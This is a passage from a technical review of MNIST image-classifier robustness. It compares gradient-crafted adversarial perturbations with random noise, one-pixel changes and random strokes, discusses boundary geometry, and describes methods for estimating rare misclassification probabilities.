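If all the weights have the same magnitude, this equals $\varepsilon a \sqrt{n}$. For 784 pixels, the aligned changes shift the score by $784\,\varepsilon a$ and the random ones typically by $28\,\varepsilon a$, a ratio of 28. Unequal weights narrow the gap because a few pixels then account for most of the shift in both cases. If the weights follow a bell curve, the ratio is about 22. In the earlier four-pixel example, it was 1.8, close to the maximum of 2 for four pixels.

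The paper demonstrates the aligned case on a logistic regression, a linear two-class classifier, that separates 3s from 7s. A gradient-sign perturbation with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Because the classifier is linear, one pattern of signs works for every 3 and the reverse pattern works for every 7. To a person, the pattern has no obvious connection with the difference between the two digits.

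The paper argues that neural networks are close enough to linear, because designers choose units that behave almost linearly to make training easier. The success of a one-step attack fits this view, although the large gap between one-step and twenty-step attacks at ε = 0.15 shows that slopes change over such distances.

Both calculations compare random with crafted changes for a known $\ell$ or known weights, but neither explains why the boundary is close. A classifier could have the same ratio of 28 with boundaries so far away that even the crafted perturbation would have to redraw the digit to cross them.

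### The square-root law

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, fix a random direction and ask how far along it an image must move before the classifier's answer changes, rather than fixing the length of the noise and asking how often it succeeds. They also consider an attacker who can combine only $m$ given random patterns of pixel changes, in any strengths. The available perturbations form an $m$-dimensional subspace $S$ of the $d$-dimensional pixel space. With $m = 1$ the direction is entirely random, and with $m = d$ the attacker can craft any perturbation.

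Let $\|r^*\|$ be the boundary distance and $\|r_S^*\|$ the length of the shortest perturbation in $S$ that changes the answer. For a linear classifier, the theorem states that with high probability

$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\| \;\le\; \|r_S^*\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\|.$$

The constants $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ depend on $m$ and on the required certainty, but not on $d$. The square root comes from how much of $u$ lies in a random subspace. The squares of $u$'s components add up to one, and a random $m$-dimensional subspace contains, on average, a fraction $m/d$ of that total. The part of $u$ inside the subspace therefore has a length of about $\sqrt{m/d}$, so a perturbation along this part must be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as one along $u$ to reach the boundary.

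On MNIST, $\sqrt{d}$ is 28, and for colour photographs of the size that Fawzi and colleagues use, it is nearly 400. Choosing the best combination of just eight random patterns, about 1% of MNIST's dimensions, reduces the factor from 28 to 10. An attack can therefore be almost entirely random and still be much shorter than noise.

For a single direction, "28 times" is only an order of magnitude, because the theorem's constants are far apart. For one pair of classes at 90% certainty, its bounds are about 9 and 920 times the shortest distance to the boundary. Assuming a flat boundary gives a narrower range. Along a random line followed in both directions, the median distance to the boundary is about 42 times the shortest one, and 90% of lines reach it at between 14 and 450 times. The average is infinite when there are only two classes, because lines almost parallel to the boundary reach it only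 very far away. The constants approach one as $m$ grows, and at the setting the paper plots, they are between 0.8 and 1.3 for $m \ge 250$.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on a convolutional LeNet trained on MNIST. They took 1,000 random images, drew a new random subspace for each and searched for the shortest perturbation in it. They report the average ratio $\|r_S^*\|/\|r^*\|$ divided by $\sqrt{d/m}$, so a value of 1 means exact agreement with the law. The last column shows the average ratio itself, recovered by multiplying the reported value by $\sqrt{d/m}$.

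| Share of dimensions, $m/d$ | Dimensions on MNIST | Predicted ratio | Measured, relative to prediction | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 196 | 2 | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 2.0 |
| 1/16 | 49 | 4 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 4.0 |
| 1/36 | about 22 | 6 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 6.2 |
| 1/64 | about 12 | 8 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 8.1 |
| 1/100 | about 8 | 10 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 10.5 |

The measured ratios agree with the prediction more closely than the theorem requires, and their spread is about what a random choice of subspace would produce. For eight dimensions and a flat boundary between two classes, the relative ratio should average 1.11 with a standard deviation of 0.33, and the measured values are 1.05 and 0.34. With ten digits the average should be somewhat lower, since a perturbation that misses one boundary may meet another.

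However, the measurements stop at eight dimensions. The factor of 28 for a completely random direction on MNIST is extrapolated from perturbations about ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, and it applies to perturbations several times longer than those.

### How much the boundary may curve

The extra length matters because a slight bend, harmless over a short distance, can bring the boundary much closer over a long one. Suppose that the boundary curves around the image like the inside of a large sphere of radius $R$. A perturbation that starts parallel to the nearest stretch of boundary would never reach a flat one, but it reaches the sphere once its length $t$ satisfies roughly

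$$t^2 \ge 2R\ell.$$

At $t = 28\ell$, this happens if $R$ is at most 392 times the boundary distance. The flat calculation describes noise of this length only if the boundary is considerably straighter than that. If the boundary instead curves away from the image, noise is even less likely to reach it.

Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature of the boundary between two classes by the size of the balls that fit against it. At each point on the boundary, they find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and keep the smaller of the two radii. The curvature κ is one divided by the smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary. A flat boundary has room for balls of any size, so its curvature is zero. They define curvature separately for each pair of classes because corners form where the boundaries of three classes meet, even in a linear classifier,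 and a corner has infinite curvature.

Their theorem for curved boundaries gives the same $\sqrt{d/m}$ law, with the lower constant multiplied by 0.875 and the upper one by 1.45, on the condition that

$$\kappa\,\|r^k\| \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{d}$$

for every class $k$ whose boundary is near enough to matter, where $\|r^k\|$ is the distance to that boundary. The factor $m/d$ follows from the sphere. A perturbation in the subspace has a squared length of about $(d/m)\,\ell^2$, so the bend displaces the boundary by about $\kappa (d/m)\,\ell^2/2$, and this is small compared with $\ell$ only if $\kappa\ell$ is small compared with $m/d$.

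The condition is hard to meet for small subspaces. With eight dimensions on MNIST and the certainty setting used above, it requires a radius of at least 2,800 boundary distances. With a single direction, it requires more than four million, mostly because $\zeta_2$ is so large there. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a boundary that fails it may still behave as if it were flat.

Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers instead of estimating κ, which is difficult in so many dimensions. Each slice contains the shortest perturbation and a random direction. The boundaries in these slices are nearly straight except where two classes' boundaries meet. In one of the three cases, the curvature measured in the slice satisfies the condition for $m = d/1000$. On MNIST, $d/1000$ is less than one dimension, so this case must involve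 larger images. A single slice could miss a bend that shows only in other directions.

The ratios in the table are better evidence for MNIST. If the boundary curved towards the digits with a radius of 50 boundary distances, the attacker with eight dimensions would reach it after about six boundary distances, but Fawzi and colleagues measured 10.5. A radius of 392 would shorten the eight-dimensional perturbation by only about a tenth, and the effect of the other digits' boundaries could hide a difference that small. The measurements therefore rule out a strong bend towards the typical digit, but they don't rule out a weak one that would still matter for wholly random noise.

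### An exponential bound

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* returns to the flat boundary with noise of a different shape. The noise is now uniform within a ball of radius δ around the image, and ε stands for the boundary distance instead of a limit on each pixel. With $n$ pixel values, the theorem bounds the flip probability of one draw by

$$p \le \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

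The bound comes from comparing two volumes. The part of the ball beyond the boundary is a cap that fits inside half of a smaller ball of radius $\sqrt{\delta^2 - \varepsilon^2}$, centred on the nearest point of the boundary. Volume grows with the $n$-th power of the radius, so the cap's share of the large ball is at most $\frac{1}{2}\big(\sqrt{\delta^2 - \varepsilon^2}/\delta\big)^n$.

For $n = 784$ the exponent is 392, so the bound is about $5 \times 10^{-50}$ at δ = 2ε, $5.6 \times 10^{-8}$ at 5ε and 0.97% at 10ε. At δ = 10ε the smaller ball's radius is 99.5% of the larger one's, but volume scales with the 784th power of the radius, so the smaller ball has less than 2% of the larger one's volume.

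Uniform noise in a ball behaves much like Gaussian noise. Nearly all of the ball's volume lies just under its surface, so in 784 dimensions more than 99.9% of draws are within 1% of the maximum length. The exact flip probability at 10ε is 0.25%, so the bound is about four times too high there. The two kinds of noise differ noticeably only in extreme cases such as δ = 2ε, where a Gaussian draw can occasionally be unusually long, but both flip probabilities are practically zero.

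At a fixed ratio of noise length to boundary distance, the bound falls exponentially as pixels are added, because the noise spreads over more directions and less of it points towards the boundary. This is consistent with the square-root law. If the noise length grew in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, the noise would still move the image as far towards the boundary, and the flip probability would stay the same.

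### The flat model against data

The same paper contains data that can test the flat model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey clothing images in MNIST's format. The researchers trained a separate convolutional network for every pair of clothing types and reported results for nine of them. They moved each correctly classified image along the loss gradient, trying 256 L2 sizes from 0 to 5 until the network's answer changed, and excluded images whose answer never changed. They then gave each remaining image 2,000 random perturbations at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the length of the gradient perturbation that had flipped it, and counted the image as flipped if any random perturbation changed the answer.

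Everything needed for a prediction is known except $n$. According to the paper's summary, each image has one value per pixel, or 784 in all, but the description of the experiment mentions a conversion to three identical colour channels, which would make 2,352. The reported perturbation sizes support the larger number. For the networks that separate dresses from coats, the crafted perturbations have an average L1 size (the sum of the absolute changes) of 50.06 and an average L2 size of 1.76. With 784 values, the average L1 size could be at most $\sqrt{784} = 28$ times the average L2 size, or 49.3.

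The observed figures below are medians over the nine networks' test images, with the lowest and highest network in brackets. The predictions assume a flat boundary at exactly the distance of the crafted perturbation.

| Noise, relative to the crafted perturbation | Images flipped at least once in 2,000 draws | Flat model, 784 values | Flat model, 2,352 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.09% (0 to 1.42%) | practically none | practically none |
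| 5 times | 13.35% (0.32 to 31.98%) | 0.002% | practically none |
| 10 times | 57.43% (49.32 to 84.58%) | 99% | 0.1% |

With 784 values, the model predicts far too few flips when the noise is 5 times as long as the crafted perturbation, and too many at 10 times. With 2,352, which is probably the correct count, it predicts too few throughout. With either count, it correctly predicts that noise of twice the crafted length does almost nothing.

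Differences in boundary distance between images cannot explain this by themselves. They matter when every image gets the same amount of noise, as in the 2013 experiments. Here the noise was scaled to the size of each image's own crafted perturbation. If that perturbation had been the shortest one reaching the boundary, and the boundary had been flat, garments near the boundary and far from it would have had the same flip probability.

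The crafted perturbation may well have been longer than the distance to the boundary, because it followed a single direction computed at the original image. In a flat model with 2,352 values, an image has an even chance of at least one flip in 2,000 draws when the noise is about 14 times its boundary distance. This would explain the observed figures if the crafted perturbation was at least 1.4 times too long for somewhat more than half of the images, 2.9 times too long for about 13% and seven times too long for about one in a thousand. Errors of this size are plausible for such a simple attack. The same explanation would fail with 784 values. For noise 10 times as long as the crafted perturbation, that model already predicts more than the observed 57%, and a shorter boundary distance would raise the prediction further.

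There is direct evidence that the attack sometimes did badly at finding the nearest boundary. For three of the nine networks, between 0.02% and 0.06% of training images flipped under random noise no longer than the crafted perturbation. If the boundary were flat and at the crafted distance, 2,000 draws would have had no realistic chance of producing such a flip. In the median network, the attack also found no flip for 47% of correctly classified test images, even though it could go up to an L2 size of 5. Some of those images may be far from the boundary, but for others the attack may have chosen a poor direction.

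The paper proves that for its linear classifier, the gradient points along the shortest route to the boundary. So if the attack on the network is much longer than necessary, the network's score must be nonlinear between the image and the boundary, even if the boundary is flat.

The boundary's curvature is another possible explanation. By the sphere calculation, if the boundary curved around the image with a radius of 50 boundary distances, noise 10 times as long as the boundary distance would cross it in about half of all draws. The LeNet measurements rule out that much curvature for a typical MNIST digit. The boundaries of the Fashion-MNIST networks could curve more, but the cruder attack is the likelier cause. Repeating the experiment with a multi-step attack would help distinguish the two explanations. A shorter crafted perturbation would also make the noise shorter, and if the boundary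 is flat, noise 10 times as long as that perturbation should then change very few predictions.

The uncertainty about $n$ doesn't affect the paper's results on colour photographs, and the flat model predicts too few flips there as well. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, it predicts almost no flips at 10 times the crafted size, but the median flip rate over nine networks was 40.57%. One photograph of a cat flipped in 83 of 2,000 draws. If the boundary were flat, that rate would put it about 0.6 from the image, but the crafted perturbation had a length of 1.94. On ImageNet, with 150,528 values per image, only 2.5% of susceptible images flipped for one network and 1.4% for another. The theory correctly predicts that flips become rarer as the number of values per image grows, but the flat model would have predicted no flips on ImageNet.

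### When the margin disappears

The paper also includes models of how a classifier can be accurate and insensitive to noise while nearly all its images are close to the boundary. The simplest has two classes, each filling a ball of radius 1, with the centres 2ε apart and a flat boundary halfway between them. The balls overlap heavily when ε is small, but nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any plane through its centre, so most points are about ε from the boundary, on the correct side.

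With ε = 0.1 and 784 dimensions, the model resembles the experiments. The distances to the boundary average 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.036, and the classifier is right on 99.7% of points. A crafted perturbation of length 0.2 changes the classifier's answer on almost all points. Random noise of the same length raises the error rate only from 0.26% to 0.30%, and noise of length 1 raises it to 2.4%.

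The model shows that the combination is possible, but not that it arises this way on MNIST, because real digits don't fill a ball and many of their border pixels are always blank. The paper extends its results to other distributions and to boundaries with limited slopes. The decline is exponential only if the distance to the boundary doesn't shrink as the number of dimensions grows.

A second model, in which each class fills half a ball, shows what happens without that condition. The flat faces of the two halves are parallel, 2ε apart, and the boundary runs midway between them. In high dimensions most points of a half-ball lie very near its flat face, typically at a distance on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Noise of length δ moves a point towards the boundary by about $\delta/\sqrt{n}$. If there is a gap, every point is at least ε from the boundary, and as $n$ grows the noise moves the points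 by less and less in comparison with ε. If the faces touch, the typical distance and the typical movement shrink at the same rate, and the flip probability settles at a constant,

$$\frac{\arctan \delta}{\pi},$$

which is 25% for noise of length 1. The paper proves that the probability doesn't fall to zero and confirms in simulations that it stays nearly constant as dimensions are added.

In this case, extra dimensions no longer protect against noise of a fixed length. The paper describes this as the gap between random and crafted perturbations disappearing, but the shortest perturbation that flips a typical point is still far smaller than the noise. With 784 dimensions and touching faces, the median distance to the boundary is about 0.024, about a fortieth of the noise length that flips a quarter of the points.

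The crafted perturbations published in 2013 had average L2 sizes well above 1 on MNIST, so moderate noise rarely carries a typical digit across the boundary. But if a digit were only 0.1 from a flat boundary, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would, before clipping, carry it across in 16% of draws.

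## Which digits random noise can move

Digits within 0.1 of the boundary are rare, but a few of them can account for nearly all the flips that moderate noise causes. This is because the flip probability, $\Phi(-\ell/\sigma)$ for a flat boundary, increases steeply as the distance $\ell$ to the boundary decreases. For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, the probability is one in a billion at a distance of 1.8, 2.3% at 0.6 and 15.9% at 0.3.

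### How a low average hides fragile digits

Take an invented test set of 1,000 correctly classified digits near a flat boundary, and add noise once to each.

| Boundary distance | Number of digits | Flip probability, σ = 0.3 | Expected flips, σ = 0.3 | Expected flips, σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 15.9% | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 2.3% | 0.9 | 10.1 |
| 1.8 | 950 | one in a billion | practically none | 21.6 |
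| All | 1,000 | | 2.5 | 35.4 |

At σ = 0.3 the flip rate is 0.25%, and practically all of those flips come from 50 fragile digits. The average boundary distance is 1.74. A digit at exactly that distance would flip about four times in a billion draws, so predicting the flip rate from the average distance would underestimate it by a factor of about 700,000.

If a digit counts as flipped when any of 1,000 noise draws changes its classification, the flip rate rises to 5%, because all 50 fragile digits flip and the other 950 almost certainly don't. Using 100,000 draws would probably flip no more digits. Under heavy noise, flips are no longer concentrated in the fragile digits, and at σ = 0.9 most flips come from the 950 ordinary ones.

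The 2013 networks must have had a larger share of fragile digits than this. If the boundary is flat, noise flips a digit at most half the time, so the 4.3% error rate under noise of 0.3 would require at least 8.6% of the digits to be close to the boundary, or 27% if they were all 0.3 away from it. The count is more direct for Robey's convolutional network, which classified roughly 2.7% of the test digits correctly without noise but incorrectly in at least two of 100 draws of uniform noise.

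### Noise around originals and around crafted images

Tabacof and Valle used noise to test whether crafted images are isolated points in pixel space or belong to larger regions that share the same wrong answer. They tested a logistic regression with an error rate of about 7.5% and a convolutional network with a rate of 0.8%. For each of their 125 correctly classified digits, they picked a wrong answer at random and searched for a small perturbation that produced it. They then added noise to both the original and the crafted image, drawing it 100 times at each level. The variance of the noise ranged from 1/32 to 32 times the variance of the crafted perturbation's pixels.

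The pixel changes in the crafted perturbations had an average standard deviation of 18.3 grey levels out of 255 for the logistic regression and 23.0 for the network. If the average change is near zero, these correspond to L2 sizes of about 2.0 and 2.5. The paper lists average changes of 28 to 31 grey levels, but these presumably include the average brightness that the preprocessing subtracts, because the paper also lists 118 for photographs that look unchanged. Reaching a randomly chosen target answer usually takes a larger perturbation than reaching the nearest wrong answer, so the L2 sizes overstate the distance to the decision boundary.

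Random noise changed the classifier's answers on the original images much less often than on the crafted ones. Yet Tabacof and Valle needed noise considerably stronger than the crafted perturbations to move all the crafted images out of the region where the classifier gives the wrong answer, so those images weren't isolated points either.

They describe these regions as pockets, but the regions don't have to be enclosed to produce the result. The boundaries of a logistic regression are flat, and the nine that separate one digit from the others cannot enclose a region in 784 dimensions. A crafted image just beyond a flat boundary is still hard to push back with random noise, because the noise moves it mostly parallel to the boundary, as it does an original. The crafted images are less stable than the originals because the search looks for the shortest perturbation that works, which leaves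 them close to the boundary, like the unlucky originals in the invented test set.

Some digits kept their classification under nearly all the noise that Tabacof and Valle tried, while others lost it early. When they matched the noise to the crafted perturbation, photographs from ImageNet usually kept their classification in nearly all of the 100 draws or in almost none. For MNIST images, the share of draws that kept the classification varied much more smoothly between these extremes. Results were similar for noise with more extreme pixel changes than a bell curve would produce. However, a sample of 125 digits is too small to measure rare kinds of digit, since a kind that makes up 0.7% of the test set would appear about once.

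### One pixel at a time

In the blog post *MNIST pixel attacks with Pytorch*, Trencseni (2019) took one convolutional network with an accuracy of 98.9% and set a single pixel to full ink in every test image. He repeated this for all 784 positions, so the search was exhaustive, not random. The network misread 110 digits even without the change. Of the rest, only 69 (about 0.7%) could be flipped by a pixel at any position. Most positions flipped at least one digit, but largely the same ones each time.

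Inking one pixel changes the image by an L2 distance of at most 1, so all 69 digits are within 1 of the boundary. Some must be much closer, because inking a typical pixel moves the image only about 1/28, or 0.036, towards or away from a flat boundary. A digit that flips at many ordinary positions is probably within a few hundredths of the boundary. At a distance of 0.036, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 would flip it in 36% of draws. A digit that flips at only one influential position could be considerably further away. The post doesn't report how many positions flip each digit, so its count of fragile digits doesn't give their flip probabilities.

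Trencseni also changed as many as 19 random pixels to full ink, and accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the number grew. He had expected the network to keep working up to some point and then fail. A wide spread of distances between digits and the decision boundary would produce a gradual decline, because different digits would be misclassified at different numbers of changed pixels.

The closest scholarly experiment only partly agrees with this informal test of one network. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) picked pixels at random in 1,000 test images from each of several datasets, trying half as many positions as an image has pixels. They called a pixel critical if altering it alone changed the network's classification, and they excluded images the network already misclassified. Critical pixels were common in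 CIFAR-10 and the SVHN house numbers but less so in MNIST, which they attribute to the many background pixels in a digit image.

Unlike Trencseni, they replaced a pixel's normalised value with a number $p$ between 1 and 100, keeping the original sign. Under the usual MNIST normalisation, a blank pixel has a value of about −0.42, so even $p = 1$ pushes it below the valid range, and no value of $p$ adds ink to it. Larger values push inked pixels out of range too. Out-of-range values can do far more damage than real ink. When Trencseni set 20 random pixels to five times full ink, his network's accuracy fell to about 50%. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's results therefore support the ranking of the datasets but can't confirm the figure of 69.

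The number is also small compared with results for attackers who choose the pixel and its colour. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) reports that such a search flipped the classification of 67.9% of CIFAR-10 images. Trencseni used only one pixel value, and he notes that trying others might reveal more vulnerable digits.

For many images, we can prove that no such change exists. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) covers every way of changing up to five pixels to any valid value, which on MNIST means 2.4 trillion sets of five positions. Its program calculates a lower limit on the gap between the correct class's score and each rival's, assuming the worst five pixels. If that limit is above zero, no such change can flip the classification. Otherwise, the program splits the sets of positions into smaller groups and tries again. It completed the proof for 87.2% of the candidate cases on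 fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones. These percentages pool MNIST with clothing images and a few colour photographs, so they aren't the share of digits that resist. Where the proof succeeds, random changes to five pixels have exactly zero probability of flipping the classification, which random sampling alone could not establish.

### Estimating a flip probability too small to sample

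The direct way to measure a digit's flip probability is to classify it under many random draws of noise and count the flips. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) found that the estimate took about 10,000 draws per image to stabilize for convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. That is enough for fragile digits but not for ordinary ones. If none of 10,000 draws flips a digit, its flip probability could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence. Measuring a probability $p$ to within about 10% takes roughly $100/p$ draws, or 100 billion for a probability of one in a billion.

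Han and colleagues replace the sampling with a formula. Let $g(x)$ be the score of the correct digit minus the score of a rival. If the gap changes at a steady rate near the image, the distance to the boundary with that rival is the gap divided by the length of its gradient, and the flip probability for two classes is

$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{g(x)}{\sigma\,\|\nabla g(x)\|_2}\right).$$

Adding up nine such probabilities, one for each rival digit, would count some noisy images twice. A digit with two boundaries 2σ away has a flip probability of 2.3% if the boundaries coincide and 4.5% if they are perpendicular. Han and colleagues handle the overlap with a nine-dimensional bell curve that accounts for the angles between the boundaries. The formula is exact for a linear classifier. For a network, it becomes less reliable as the noise grows, because the slopes at the image no longer hold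 as far out as the noise reaches. Han and colleagues therefore also derived a version that averages over a wider area.

Importance sampling still draws noise at random, but centres it on the nearest point of the boundary instead of on the digit, so about half the draws flip. Each flip is weighted by the ratio of its probability under the original noise to its probability under the shifted noise. For a digit 1.8 from a flat boundary and σ = 0.3, a flip at the boundary has a weight of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. One centre is enough for a flat boundary, but the boundary of a typical network consists of many flat pieces, and several of them may each need their own centre. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) tries this on an MNIST network with just two layers of 20 units and reports that the number of centres needed is huge.

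Splitting avoids the need to locate the boundary. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. For each noisy image they compute $s$, the highest rival score minus the correct digit's score, so the answer flips when $s$ reaches zero. They then choose rising levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$ and use the identity

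$$p = P(s \ge L_1)\cdot P(s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1)\cdots P(s \ge 0 \mid s \ge L_{K-1}).$$

Each factor is the chance of getting from one level to the next, and the levels are close enough together that each factor is easy to estimate.

Suppose the correct digit leads by 2.8 points, so $s = -2.8$ without noise. The method draws 10,000 noisy images and keeps the 1,000 with the highest $s$. If the lowest $s$ among these is −2.3, that becomes the first level, and it contributes a factor of 0.1 to the estimate because a tenth of the images reached it. The method copies the survivors until there are 10,000 images again and moves each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that breaks the limit on the noise or takes $s$ below −2.3. This produces a new batch of typical noisy images that have reached the first level. The best tenth of that batch sets the second level, and so on. If the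 method sets eight levels this way and 30% of the ninth batch flips, the estimated probability of a flip is 0.1⁸ × 0.3, or three in a billion.

Every small step needs an evaluation of the network. With 1,000 steps per image, this example takes about 80 million evaluations, against more than 30 billion for plain sampling at 10% accuracy. The advantage depends on how rare the flip is. For a probability of one in 100,000, the same settings would take about 40 million evaluations, while plain sampling would need only 10 million. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of evaluations for splitting in that case at about 100,000, but it counts only one evaluation per image at each stage.

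Webb and colleagues tested splitting on ten MNIST digits and a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units. They used uniform noise within an L∞ limit instead of Gaussian noise. Where flips were common enough for comparison, the estimates closely matched those from plain sampling with five billion draws. Each estimate took about twenty minutes with plain sampling and a few minutes with splitting. Splitting was acceptably accurate with 250 steps per stage and highly accurate with 1,000.

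Even the largest change that uniform noise can make may be too small to reach the boundary. The flip probability is then zero, and the levels would keep rising forever without reaching the boundary. Webb and colleagues therefore stop and report zero when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, which in one experiment was $e^{-250}$, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. They warn that the method may miss a crafted perturbation, which can still exist when the flip probability is below the minimum.

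Wang and colleagues found a much larger error in an existing version of splitting. They made a million draws for each of 100 MNIST digits, deliberately including some that had flipped under perturbation and some that hadn't. The average flip probability was 0.40% for this selection, which doesn't represent MNIST as a whole. The existing version estimated 0.96%, about 2.4 times as high. Wang and colleagues blame a badly set threshold, which made the method declare failures too early. Webb and colleagues avoid this problem on MNIST because their last level, $s = 0$, is the flip itself.

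The new method replaces the score gap with a measure of closeness to known failures, in a space that a separate network has learned from labelled examples. Five variants gave averages between 0.402% and 0.403%. The accuracy is impressive, but the method needs examples of flips before it starts, and it used 660,000 to 715,000 evaluations per digit, only about a third fewer than the million draws that provided the reference. Wang and colleagues count 20 to 37 false positives for the new variants and 70 for the old method. If a false positive means a digit with no flip in the million draws, some of these digits may in fact be flippable, because a digit with a flip probability of one in a hundred million would nearly always show no flip in a million draws.

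### What fragile digits have in common

Under the formula from Han and colleagues, the digits that random noise can move have a score gap that is small compared with the slope of that gap. Two digits with the same gap can therefore differ in how easily noise flips them. For example, if the top score leads the runner-up by 2.8 points for both digits, but the gap's gradient has a length of 2 at one and 7 at the other, their distances to the boundary are about 1.4 and 0.4. Noise of 0.3 would flip the first about 1.5 times in a million draws and the second in 9% of draws.

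High confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether noise can change the prediction. When only one other digit is plausible, a lead of 2.8 points gives a softmax probability of 94%. Tripling all the scores raises this to 99.98%, but it also triples how fast the scores change with the pixels, so the decision boundary stays where it was and noise changes the predicted digit just as often.

Ambiguous handwriting could plausibly explain a small gap. A 4 whose top nearly closes looks much like a 9, so a boundary between the two digits has to pass near it. Ambiguity could also explain a doubtful label, if the labeler had to choose between two readings. But neither Trencseni nor Tabacof and Valle checked whether people find their fragile digits hard to read. Trencseni singles out one example, a 1 that his network classified as a 3 after he inked a pixel in the top row, far from any normal stroke.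 It is image 3,906, which puts it among the harder digits from high-school students, but one case is weak evidence. His network misclassified 110 digits before any change, and the 69 fragile ones may be the next most difficult. Asking people to label the fragile digits without seeing the official labels would directly test whether they are ambiguous.

Han and colleagues also report that standard models are significantly more robust on some classes than on others. It remains an open question whether independently trained networks are fragile on the same individual digits. Tabacof and Valle studied their two MNIST classifiers separately, and Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report averages over images. The networks' sets of fragile digits should overlap heavily if ambiguous handwriting is the main cause, and less if fragility depends more on accidents of training.

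An experiment by Webb and colleagues shows that which digits noise can flip depends at least partly on the classifier. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST normally, then continued training it to reduce the worst loss within an L∞ limit, which they raised gradually from 0.01 to 0.1. As training continued, they estimated how likely uniform noise was to flip each of 50 test digits. These probabilities differed widely from the start, although the network was already mostly robust to noise within 0.1. The extra training improved robustness to noise within 0.2. Robustness to noise within 0.3 also improved at first, but began to fall after about 20 passes through the training set. Some digits benefited much more than others, and noise within 0.1 could still flip one digit when training ended.

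## What random strokes do

A random stroke changes far fewer pixels than random noise, but it changes each of them by much more. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 alters all 784 pixels, about two-thirds of them by less than 0.1. A thin line across 25 blank pixels changes each from 0 to 1, for a total L2 size of 5. Those 25 pixels are also neighbours, all change in the same direction, and together look like part of a handwritten digit.

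Giulivi, Jere and colleagues, in *Adversarial Scratches*, describe strokes as Bézier curves, a standard tool in computer graphics. The kind they use depends on three points:

$$B(t) = (1-t)^2 P_0 + 2(1-t)t\,P_1 + t^2 P_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The curve starts at $P_0$, bends towards $P_1$ and ends at $P_2$. Giulivi and colleagues search for points that fool a classifier, but choosing the three points at random gives a random stroke. Six random numbers define the stroke's path, compared with 784 for noise.

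### Why the calculation for noise does not carry over

Near a flat boundary, independent noise has little effect because the effects of its many small changes mostly cancel. A stroke's changes all have the same sign, so whether their effects cancel depends on the classifier. Let $u$ again be the direction that leads straight to the boundary. A stroke that inks $k$ blank pixels moves the image towards the boundary by the sum of $u$'s components at those pixels.

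Suppose that the components of $u$ average zero over the image and that the stroke is equally likely to cover any pixel. Write ρ for the average correlation between the components at two pixels of the same stroke. The root mean square movement towards the boundary is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\big(1 + (k-1)\rho\big)}{784}}.$$

With $k = 25$ and ρ = 0, this is 0.18, the same as for Gaussian noise with an L2 size of 5. It rises to 0.64 with ρ = 0.5 and to 0.89 with ρ = 1, when $u$ is constant along every stroke. If the movements follow a bell curve, the flip probability for a digit at a distance of 1.8 from the boundary is practically zero for ρ = 0, 0.26% for ρ = 0.5 and 2.2% for ρ = 1. The stroke has the same number of pixels and the same L2 size in all three cases.

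It isn't obvious how large ρ is for a real classifier. Giulivi and colleagues chose Bézier curves on the intuition that they add patterns that convolutional networks are sensitive to, but the pattern that made the linear classifier of 3s and 7s fail had no obvious connection with the shapes of the digits. If the components of $u$ vary randomly from pixel to pixel, ρ is close to zero and a stroke is no more effective than the same ink scattered over the image.

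The assumption of a zero average can also fail, because a stroke only adds ink, whereas noise both adds and removes it, at least before clipping. If extra ink almost anywhere counts as evidence against a 1, nearly every stroke pushes a 1 towards the classifier's decision boundary.

### Lines and noise on the same digits

Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, altered the MNIST test images in 15 ways, which they call corruptions, that don't depend on the classifier under test. Two of the corruptions draw random lines over the digit, one a randomly oriented zigzag and the other a dotted line. A third, stripe, inverts the pixels in a vertical band down the middle of the image, so its position isn't random. A fourth, spatter, covers small regions with random splotches.

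Two others are shot noise and impulse noise. Shot noise grows with a pixel's brightness and leaves blank pixels blank, while impulse noise sets scattered pixels to blank or full ink. Impulse noise is the closer comparison for a stroke because it can add ink to blank pixels.

The table converts the accuracies to error rates. The ordinary network is a simple convolutional network. The second network is also convolutional but has a different design, and it had adversarial training, meaning it learned from images altered by PGD. The capsule network groups its units into vectors. ABS is a generative model that classifies a digit by how well it can reproduce the image.

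| Corruption | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Capsule network | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78% | 1.60% | 0.61% | 1.01% |
| Shot noise | 1.74% | 1.95% | 1.73% | 2.66% |
| Impulse noise | 4.80% | 42.53% | 14.55% | 2.90% |
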